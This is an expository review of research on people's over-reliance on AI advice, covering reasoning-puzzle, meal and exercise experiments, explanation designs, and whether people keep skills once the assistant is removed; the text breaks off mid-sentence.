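# Over-reliance on AI advice and what people can still do once the assistant is removed

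## Following advice, learning from it and keeping what was learned

People use AI assistants to judge news stories, reach diagnoses, solve mathematics problems and write code, and they usually do better with the assistant than alone. Some research covers over-reliance, in which people follow wrong advice from an AI system. Other research covers how well people handle cases they have not seen before once the assistant is gone. The two topics overlap because the way people handle advice may affect both whether they accept a wrong answer and whether they can later manage alone.

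*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) discusses the claim that adults who rarely exercise perform better with a certain sports drink. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, so the right response is to withhold judgement. Suppose that Ana and Ben both ask an AI assistant, which correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. Ana copies the answer. Ben reads the evidence, checks whether the trial tested the people the claim is about, sees that it did not, and gives the same answer. A month later, with no assistant, each of them comes across a claim that a reading app helps adults learning a second language. The only trial tested children. Would each of them recognise that this evidence is also insufficient?

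Ben seems better prepared for the reading app than Ana, because he has practised a question that works on any topic, while she has learned a fact about a sports drink. But Ben may have forgotten the question or may not notice that it applies to the app, and Ana may have learned the question from the assistant's reasons without ever trying it herself. Trattner's theory holds that people learn mainly from the tests of evidence they carry out themselves. So far the theory rests on earlier literature and on simulations, and Trattner does not offer the simulations as evidence that people really learn this way.

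An assistant's *recommendation* is the answer it proposes. Its *explanation* is the reasons or facts it gives, and it can give either one without the other. A *check* is a person's own attempt to test whether the evidence supports the answer. Ben made one, and it would still have been a check if he had got it wrong. *Deference* is adopting the answer without working out whether it is right, as Ana did.

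### Reliance and over-reliance

Relying on advice means acting on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat reliance as behaviour and trust as a state of mind. Someone who doubts a system may still use it to save time. *Over-reliance* is following an AI's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish over-reliance from overdependence. Over-reliance happens in a single instance, while overdependence is a long-running habit of replacing one's own judgement with the system's, and either can occur without the other.

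Counting how often people agree with an AI does not measure any of this, since a person who agrees nine times out of ten might have given the same nine answers alone. When Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed the field, they left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, and kept 22 papers. Twenty of those used a step-by-step procedure. In its usual form, people answer alone, see the advice and then give a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the results like this:

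| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

The scheme is clear but narrow, because it counts over-reliance only in people whose first answer was right. It misses people who did not know the answer and accepted wrong advice that a minute's checking would have exposed. The broader definition mentions a check so that it includes them.

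Following advice is often sensible, even when it turns out badly. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 questions, the person alone would make about 40,000 mistakes and the AI about one. An unsure person who follows the AI on that one question has been unlucky. Fok and Weld would therefore judge reliance by strategy, and call it appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. This requires people to know how good the AI is at that kind of question, and Fok and Weld accept that poor estimates can make results worse. Experimenters, who know the right answers, commonly judge reliance by outcome instead. Their counts of over-reliance show how often wrong advice did damage, but not whether people were foolish to follow it.

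Following advice does not show a failure to learn either, since Ben followed it too and still learned. Even Ana's deference may do her no harm if she never needs the skill. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about calculators: losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little when the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They doubt that this argument applies to language models, which people use for reasoning and judgement in general and which still make errors.

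### Performance and learning

The concern that help can leave people less capable is older than chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators of industrial plants who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to step in when the plant needs unusual skill. People also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also reported a concern that the monitors of the day were relying on skills from their years of manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

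Her short conceptual paper on process control gives a reason to look for an effect but doesn't estimate its size. It raises two separate concerns, that a skill can fade and that it can fail to form in the first place. Either or both could explain a poor score without the assistant.

In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as what an observer can measure during practice or right after it, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later use. Their review collects cases in which performance during practice did not match learning. In a 1979 experiment by J. B. Shea and Morgan, people practised three patterns of arm movement. Some did all 18 trials of one pattern before starting the next, while others did the same trials in a mixed order. The people who took one pattern at a time were faster during practice, but those who had practised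 in mixed order did better overall on tests 10 minutes and 10 days later. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) found the same reversal with problems about the volume of geometric shapes, using a test one week after practice. Anyone who chose between the two methods by watching people practise would have picked the one that led to worse results later. Soderstrom and Bjork also review evidence that learners often take their own good performance in practice as a sign of lasting learning.

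*Assisted performance* is how well a person does while the AI is available, and *unassisted performance* is how well the same person does without it. *Learning* is a change in what a person can do that remains when the help is gone. *Transfer* is applying what was learned to items the person did not practice, and *retention* is how much of it remains after a stated delay. Researchers do not always keep these apart. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) discuss a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on "student learning" and found a large benefit. They think the figure probably reflects immediate success at the task.

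### Four outcomes that sound alike

"AI improved people's judgement" can refer to at least four results.

A finding that AI advice helped people may mean that they gave better answers while they had the AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether the AI's answers were right. In their first experiment, people with the AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. These figures don't measure what participants could do afterwards, without the AI.

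Keeping what was learned may mean no longer believing one false claim. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) links a surge in poisonings in Iran during the COVID-19 pandemic to the false belief that drinking alcohol disinfectant could prevent or treat the disease. A conversation that ended this belief could have saved a life, even if the person became no better at judging the next rumour. Earlier research had found that conversations with an AI can lastingly reduce belief in false information. Building on that finding, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked whether people also learn to spot false information for themselves.

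Third, a study can measure skill on new items a few minutes later. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) set 12 fraction problems and gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning and set everyone three more problems. Participants who had had access to the AI did worse on those three than those who never had it. A test this soon can pick up both lasting changes and passing ones, such as annoyance at losing the tool.

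The last is skill on new items after weeks, which can mean weeks of use or weeks without practice. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged news items, discussed them with an AI and then judged unseen items alone. The AI improved their judgements by 21% on average while they had it, but their unassisted performance on new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0. This study measured skill after weeks of use, whereas a test of retention needs a gap of weeks between the last practice session and the test, as in memory experiments.

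### The basic experiment

Most of the useful evidence comes from variations on one design. Researchers first measure how well people do alone. They then randomly assign people to practise with an AI or to do something else. Finally, everyone takes a test without AI on items nobody practised.

The people who do something else are the *comparison group*, and the result means little without them. Suppose one group scores 50% at baseline and 60% on the final test after practising with an AI. A second group spends the same time on the same items without AI and goes from 50% to 70%, while a third does an unrelated task and stays at 50%. Practice with the AI taught people something, but less than practising alone would have. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, recommends both comparisons for this reason and formally defines the effect of practice as a difference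 from a named alternative. Trattner also points out that Rani and colleagues had no group that went through the month without AI, so the fall they observed may have had some other cause, such as boredom.

Differences between test items can also be mistaken for learning. *Bad News* is a browser game that teaches players the tricks of misinformation by having them spread it. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people in India before and after they played, and found that players were better at telling true headlines from false ones afterwards. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no improvement. The first result is no longer safe to rely on, though the swap may not be the whole reason the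 results differed, because the studies' samples and recruitment also differed.

### Better discrimination or a changed tendency

Accuracy can rise even when people have become no better at telling one kind of case from another. Suppose a person accepts 80% of true headlines and rejects 60% of false ones. Training then makes the person more suspicious of everything, so they accept 60% of the true headlines and reject 80% of the false ones. Someone who started from the same place and really improved would still accept 80% of true headlines but would now reject 80% of false ones.

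| | True headlines accepted | False headlines rejected | Accuracy on 25 true and 75 false | Accuracy on 90 true and 10 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 65% | 78% |
| More suspicious | 60% | 80% | 75% | 62% |
| Better at telling them apart | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Suspicion alone raises the score by 10 points on a test made up mostly of false headlines, but lowers it by 16 in a news feed made up mostly of true ones. It changes a person's *response tendency*, a general leaning towards one answer. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate this tendency from discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. It converts the shares of true and false headlines a person accepts to positions on a normal curve, and measures discrimination as the difference between them. That difference is 1.09 both before training and after the turn to suspicion,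 compared with 1.68 for the person who really improved.

The Indian tests of *Bad News* used this mix of 25 to 75, with two true headlines and six false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the available data on the game with methods that separate the two effects. In all but two cases, one of them the Indian study, they found that players had become more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that a game with this effect could do harm on a large scale, because people see more true news than false.

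People who catch an AI assistant's mistakes may learn to examine evidence, or they may only become warier of whatever they read next. Reporting their scores on true and false items separately helps to show which has happened.

### Reading the numbers

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 United States intelligence analysts half an hour of training in spotting AI-generated images. Their accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, a gain of 9 percentage points (81 minus 72), or 12.5% of the starting score. Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points, so the training had not just made the analysts more likely to call any image fake.

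The 95% confidence interval for the 9-point gain ran from 2.7 to 15.4 points. This is roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The interval excludes zero, so some improvement is likely, but with only 32 analysts its size is uncertain. If the interval had run from −10 to +12 points, the study could not have shown whether there was a gain, a loss or no difference. To claim no difference, researchers need a narrow interval that stays within limits they chose beforehand.

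To compare results from tests with different scales, researchers use the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how far scores spread around their average. If exam scores have an SD of 10 marks, a gain of 5 marks is 0.5 SD. The benefit in the meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues criticise was about 0.7 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to above roughly three quarters of it. The SD shows only the size of a gain, so 0.7 SD on an essay written with ChatGPT open looks the same in a table as 0.7 SD on a closed-book exam a month later.

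## Reasoning puzzles: how often people follow wrong advice

Puzzles with a single right answer are convenient for studying over-reliance because researchers can arrange in advance when the AI will be wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used two kinds. RAVEN puzzles show a grid of patterns with one panel missing, which solvers pick from eight options by working out the rules behind the shapes. LSAT questions come from the admission test for American law schools and ask about a short written argument, for which participants chose among four answers.

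In the first of three experiments, 27 master's students answered each RAVEN puzzle alone, then saw the AI's recommendation, then its explanation, and could change their answer after each. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after the recommendation and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after the recommendation (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made people more confident but not more accurate, though with so few participants a small gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

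### Shapes and arguments

For the other two experiments, the researchers selected hard puzzles so that the AI answered six of every ten correctly. Each group had 20 students. In the RAVEN experiment, one group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four saw the AI's recommendation, either by itself or with an explanation by a language model, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's choice, or a probability for each option. These groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences among them.

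Cohen and colleagues also report two rates that overall accuracy doesn't show. *Agreement* is how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right. *Recovery* is how often they chose the right answer when the AI was wrong. People who rejected the AI's wrong answer but picked another wrong one don't count as recovering, so a low recovery rate is not entirely due to over-reliance.

| Puzzle | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
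|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| RAVEN | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The RAVEN rows are only weak evidence against fluent explanations. With 20 people per group each seeing four wrong answers, the recovery rates represent 13 and 30 successes out of 80. The differences among the four assisted groups fell just short of statistical significance for recovery (p = .055) and well short for agreement. The explanation group also got its answers and reasons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a specialised network for RAVEN puzzles. The researchers chose the ten puzzles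 separately for each form of support, so the people who saw probabilities may have faced mistakes that were easier to correct.

In the LSAT experiment, where all the answers came from ChatGPT-5, the group given language-model explanations did best on both rates. It was the only group to beat 60%, the score from copying the AI every time. Its advantage in accuracy over each of the other groups was statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is slightly weaker, because the paper reports the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, probably through a copying error. Nobody answered the LSAT questions without AI advice, so the experiment cannot show how much the AI helped, or whether a recommendation without an explanation helped at all.

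Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations did well with arguments and badly with shapes because people can compare a verbal explanation directly with a verbal argument, but have to translate words about shapes back into a picture. The explanations also differed. The researchers asked Claude for the logic behind its best choice, but asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options, which may have given people more to compare. The expert explanations, borrowed from an older experiment, included arguments that researchers had written to support wrong answers. Because the puzzle, the model and the style of explanation all changed together, the experiments can't separate their effects.

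### How reliable advice must be to help

Advice that people sometimes follow wrongly can still help them on average. Suppose they get a share H of the answers right alone, R when the AI is right and W when it is wrong. If the AI is right a share p of the time, their average accuracy with it is pR + (1 − p)W. This equals H when

p = (H − W) / (R − W).

All three figures come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In its first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions of a kind that tends to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people first think of 10. Participants in the AI group could open a chat with GPT-4o, which gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

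People without the AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% right when its advice was wrong, a gain of 25.2 points and a loss of 14.3. At those rates, the AI has to be right about 36% of the time for people to do as well with it as without it.

That is surprisingly low. An AI that is right 40% of the time is worse at these puzzles than the participants were alone, yet by this calculation it would raise their accuracy slightly, to 47%. People who copied every answer would be only as accurate as the AI, so they would need it to be right at least 45.8% of the time to do as well as they would alone. The participants could benefit from a less accurate AI because they were somewhat selective. They opened the chat on only about half the puzzles, perhaps mainly those they could not solve. Once they had opened it, they rejected 20.2% of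 its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, so they still followed wrong advice about four times out of five.

The break-even point depends on how well people do alone. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and immediately told them whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they saw, against 20.0% in the unpaid group. They also did better on a puzzle without the AI, with 64.2% right against 42.4%. The formula gives a break-even point of about 53% with payment and feedback and 31% without. People who tried harder resisted more bad advice, but they also needed advice less, so it had to be better to be worth having. These estimates are rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without the AI.

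The same calculation for the RAVEN puzzles with language-model explanations gives about 12%, because people did so badly on their own. It gives no sensible answer for the group that saw probabilities, since they recovered from wrong advice more often (37.5%) than the unaided group solved puzzles (24.6%). That group's puzzles may have been easier. The display may also have helped when the AI's first choice was wrong, by showing a fairly high probability for the right answer.

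These thresholds all treat every mistake as equally serious. They also assume that people would respond to a much better or worse AI in the same way, which is doubtful if they notice its errors. Under those assumptions, an AI that was right 90% of the time would have raised Shaw and Nave's first group from the 45.8% they scored alone to about 67%, so people can over-rely on AI often and still benefit greatly on average.

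### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people notice when those reasons are bad, as many researchers expected. They pointed out that although explanations had raised accuracy in early experiments, the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. They therefore tested 1,626 people with an AI of roughly human accuracy, on LSAT questions and on judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive.

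Adding explanations to the AI's recommendation and confidence did not significantly improve people's accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw its recommendation and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the words behind its choice got 88%. Explanations generally made people more willing to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. On the book reviews, though, people who saw an explanation of the AI's choice did somewhat better when it was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious to a human reader.

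*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argued that explanations were not working because people did not read them closely enough, and tested ways to make people think first. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing them, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for them. The paper calls these three designs *cognitive forcing*.

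When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Forcing raised this to 27% and reduced the rate of following the wrong advice from 64% to 48%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Overall accuracy did not improve, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. This implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points on questions where the AI was right, roughly cancelling the gain where it was wrong. Answering first was not significantly better than the other two forcing designs. People also tended to do worst on questions the AI got wrong when using the designs they trusted and liked most.

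In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued instead that people skip checking the AI's answer when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In one version, the AI explained its answer by highlighting a path to its chosen exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in easy and medium mazes, but reduced it in the hardest ones, where solving the maze unaided was a lot of work and following the path was not.

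Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but did not help, because people had to trace them through the maze step by step. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong answers. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents a maze also reduced over-reliance. This is good evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against what they may gain from it. The mazes were a favourable case, though, because every wrong explanation contained a visible error. A language model can argue smoothly for a wrong answer without making one.

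Later work suggests that both remedies work only under some conditions. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, giving people part of an explanation reduced over-reliance compared with giving none, both in finding shortest paths and in correcting spelling and grammar. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although participants thought it more helpful, and combining the two questions did not help further. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

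Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a pattern close to Bansal's for explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy, but mainly by making people follow the AI more, which helps when it is usually right. They did not make people better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The better-supported view is that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make a mistake quick to see and people have a reason to look. The older hope that explanations would do this by themselves has not held up.

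### Agreement rates and learning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. On items where the AI was wrong, tutors who saw its bare recommendation gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time, and non-tutors did so 76% of the time. But people with no AI gave that answer just over half the time, so the advice accounted for only part of the agreement.

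Agreement does not measure learning, since Ana and Ben both agreed with right advice. Recovery does not measure it either, because someone who corrects the AI on an LSAT question may have known how to solve it before the experiment, and someone who accepts a bad answer may study the explanation and do better next time. Cohen and colleagues ended their experiments without giving anyone new puzzles to solve alone.

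Shaw and Nave included a puzzle without the AI as a baseline, but they placed it at a random point among the others. People who received payment and feedback scored over 20 points higher on it than the unpaid group. Some may have learned from the feedback, but they were also being paid for that answer, and extra effort alone could have produced the difference.

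## Meal comparisons: AI explanations with and without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used a quiz about food to test what people learn from an AI's advice. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and picked the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat.

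Some questions came with advice from a simulated "Meal Assistant". Its advice was always right, but the researchers told participants it was right only most of the time. The experiments therefore show what people learn from perfect advice that they have some reason to doubt.

### Three questions for each fact

Participants answered three questions about each of eight facts, with different meals each time. They answered the first alone to show what they already knew, the second with some form of help, and the third alone to show what they had learned. The 24 questions came in mixed order. The researchers randomly assigned a form of help to each fact, so the same person might get the AI's advice about avocados but not about soybeans.

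Two forms of help involved no AI. With right-or-wrong feedback, people answered and then saw "Correct" or "Not quite". Earlier research with this kind of quiz had found that people learned no more from such feedback than from none. With explanation feedback, people also saw the relevant fact after answering, worded exactly as in the AI's explanations.

The researchers scored improvement as *normalised change*, the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. If F is the share of questions a person gets right at first and L the share they get right later, the score is

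c = (L − F) / (1 − F) when L is higher than F,

c = (L − F) / F when L is lower than F,

and zero when they are equal. Someone who goes from one right answer out of three to two out of three has made half of the possible gain and scores 0.5. Someone who goes from two to three has made all of it and scores 1. Dropping from two to one loses half of what the person had, for a score of −0.5. Gajos and Mamykina calculated one score for the questions with help, to measure the immediate benefit, and another for the final questions, to measure learning.

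The average learning score can be above zero even if nobody learns anything. Suppose people answer two questions before and two after, with a 70% chance of getting each one right both times. Their average score is about 0.08, because going from one right answer to two counts as +1, while going from two to one counts as only −0.5. A learning score therefore means little until it is compared with the score for another form of help. Individual scores are also very rough, because eight facts were divided among three forms of help, leaving only two or three questions per person for each form.

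### What people learned

Each experiment tried one kind of AI help against the two kinds of feedback.

| AI help | People | Immediate benefit of AI help | Learning from AI help | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback | Learning from explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
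| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers while they had it. The feedback conditions scored between 0.11 and 0.18 at that stage, as one would expect, because the feedback came too late to help with the current question.

However, people who saw the recommendation and explanation together learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right, and significantly less than from reading the same explanation as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina expected people to learn if they answered before seeing the AI's advice, a design that had reduced over-reliance in earlier work, but people did not learn in this condition either. When the AI gave the explanation without a recommendation, people learned significantly more than from right-or-wrong feedback and about as much as from explanation feedback. Repeating this experiment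 with new participants (the paper gives their number as both 270 and 300) produced the same pattern.

Separate experiments tested explanations alone and explanations with a recommendation, each on different people. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. Recruitment probably doesn't explain the result, because the repeat used only volunteers and they still learned.

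### Why the recommendation might matter

Gajos and Mamykina think a recommendation lets people answer the question without using the explanation. Someone told only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to find the avocado in one of the pictures and use that fact to choose between the meals. The idea came from research on navigation aids by Dey, Karahalios and Fu, who found that people shown their position on a map without turn arrows found their way just as well as people with arrows and learned more about the area. In the meal experiments, the researchers inferred how closely people read the explanations from how much people learned, and did not measure it directly.

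They also consider other explanations, mainly for why answering first failed. In that experiment, people gave an answer and then read the same sentence they would have read as feedback, yet they learned far less from it. People may have paid more attention to information from human experts than from an AI, or read a comment on their own answer more carefully than optional advice. Neither idea explains all the results, because people did learn from the Meal Assistant when it gave only an explanation, which was not feedback. But either could have contributed to the poor result for answering first. The feedback also settled whether people had been right, while the Meal Assistant's recommendation, as far as they knew, might have been wrong. Trattner therefore treats this result as a limit of his theory of checking. The limit concerns explanations that come from another source and tell people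 the right answer.

The screen layout is harder to dismiss as an explanation. When the AI gave a recommendation, green arrows pointed to the recommended meal. When it gave only an explanation, they pointed to the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina reply that people learned from explanation feedback although no arrows drew attention to it. This shows that people can learn from an explanation without arrows, but not that they will read it when arrows point to an answer beside it. The arrows moved in the same experiment in which people began to learn from the AI, so the design cannot separate the effect of moving the arrows from the effect of removing the recommendation. Separating them would take a version with a recommendation and arrows pointing to the explanation.

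The final questions tested the same facts as the earlier ones but with new meals, so someone who had learned about avocados could use this on another avocado dish but not on a bean stew. The whole quiz took a median of six minutes, so it doesn't show whether anyone remembered the facts the next day. Nothing depended on the answers, and the participants had no special knowledge of nutrition. Professionals making decisions that matter might read an explanation more closely, even with a recommendation beside it.

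### When the AI makes mistakes

Some of the same researchers later compared the two designs directly, using an AI that was sometimes wrong. In the second experiment of *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 964 people chose between two sets of exercises for fictional characters. They answered nine questions alone, 15 with the AI's help, and nine more alone. The six kinds of help included an explanation without a recommendation (160 people) and a recommendation with an explanation (146 people). The other four varied the help from question to question.

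The AI favoured the worse set of exercises on four of the 15 questions, each time supporting its choice with a true but unhelpful fact. For a character who wanted to become more flexible, for example, it might point out that running would make full use of their capacity for intense exercise.

The results depended on people's *need for cognition*, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. Among people low in this trait, those who got only explanations learned more than those who also got recommendations (p = .04). They also over-relied on the AI more (p = .04). Among people high in the trait, explanations alone had no clear advantage. This is fairly weak support for leaving out the recommendation, because overall learning did not differ significantly across the six kinds of help in either group.

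The increase in over-reliance makes sense if people were using the explanations. A fact that favours one option is a hint, and people who work out what it implies can reach the wrong answer. In the team's first experiment, with 316 people, over-reliance and learning were almost unrelated (r = 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Designers therefore can't assume that reducing over-reliance will increase learning, or the reverse.

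Gajos and Mamykina had also looked at need for cognition. When the AI gave only explanations about meals, people high in the trait had a learning score of 0.39 and people low in it 0.26. The exercise experiment instead compared two kinds of help for people with similar levels of the trait, so its result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. They could both be true if people who enjoy thinking learn from explanations whether or not a recommendation comes with them, while others need a reason to read them. No experiment here tests that directly.

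### Contrasting the answer with a likely mistake

Leaving out the recommendation is not always practical, since people often consult an AI to get one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. In their task, people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active, enjoys indoor and group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates for her.

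A *one-sided* explanation lists what makes pilates suitable: its intensity, its benefits for strength and flexibility, and that people usually do it in groups. A *contrastive* explanation compares pilates with something else the reader might have chosen. Natalie's starts with the point that many people would choose resistance training. The next point is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out anything the two exercises do equally well.

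The researchers wrote a formula that scored each exercise on how well it suited a character's fitness, goals and preferences. They fitted it once to an expert's choices, to pick the right exercise, and once to ordinary people's choices, to predict the wrong exercise people were most likely to choose. The two versions weighted the same factors differently. A program then compared the two exercises factor by factor, using the expert's weights, and GPT-4 only put the differences into sentences.

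The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. On four of the 14, the AI recommended the tempting wrong answer. The table shows each group's accuracy on the last five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five, along with its advantage over the group without AI.

| Help during practice | Accuracy alone afterwards | Advantage over no AI in SD (95% interval) |
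|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) |
| Contrast with the likely mistake | 47% | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) |

People who had seen explanations contrasting the AI's answer with the likely mistake later scored 8 percentage points higher without the AI than people who had seen one-sided explanations. The difference was 0.35 SD (interval 0.11 to 0.60), or less than half a question on a five-question test. Their scores during practice were not clearly lower, at 56% compared with 58% with one-sided explanations and about 31% without AI.

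The comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues removed people from the AI groups if they scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but they describe no such rule for the group without AI. Removing the weakest performers from only the AI groups would exaggerate the benefit of AI help. These exclusions should matter much less in comparisons between AI groups.

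It is also uncertain how much of the benefit depended on predicting the person's mistake. Contrasting the AI's answer with the predicted mistake did 0.26 SD better than contrasting it with a random alternative, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .09). A random exercise may have been a reasonable choice for many characters, which would have made the two designs more similar than they would be in medicine, where a random treatment could be absurd. Contrasting the AI's answer with the person's own first answer, which requires no prediction, did not do significantly better than a one-sided explanation.

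These results show that people can learn from an explanation that comes with a recommendation, contrary to the strongest reading of the meal experiments. The meal explanations were also contrastive, since with only two meals to choose from, a fact about avocados explained why one was fattier than the other. The results therefore do not show that contrast made the difference. Participants in the exercise experiment also had much more practice, with 14 questions about the same few factors, whereas those in the meal experiments had help with each fact only once. The repetition may have helped people learn, as may the explicit mention of a popular wrong answer.

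The contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. The alternative on those questions was also wrong, and usually worse, so comparing the two could not lead anyone to the right exercise. How competent people felt was also unrelated to how much they had learned.

### Tests with language models

In all these experiments, the explanations were factually correct, or very nearly so. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested what happens when a language model gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six alone, then 12 with or without help from GPT-4o, then six new ones alone. The AI's answers were right, but for one group the researchers had prompted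 it to give reasons that didn't fit the answers, such as describing a feature of Art Deco as typical of Art Nouveau.

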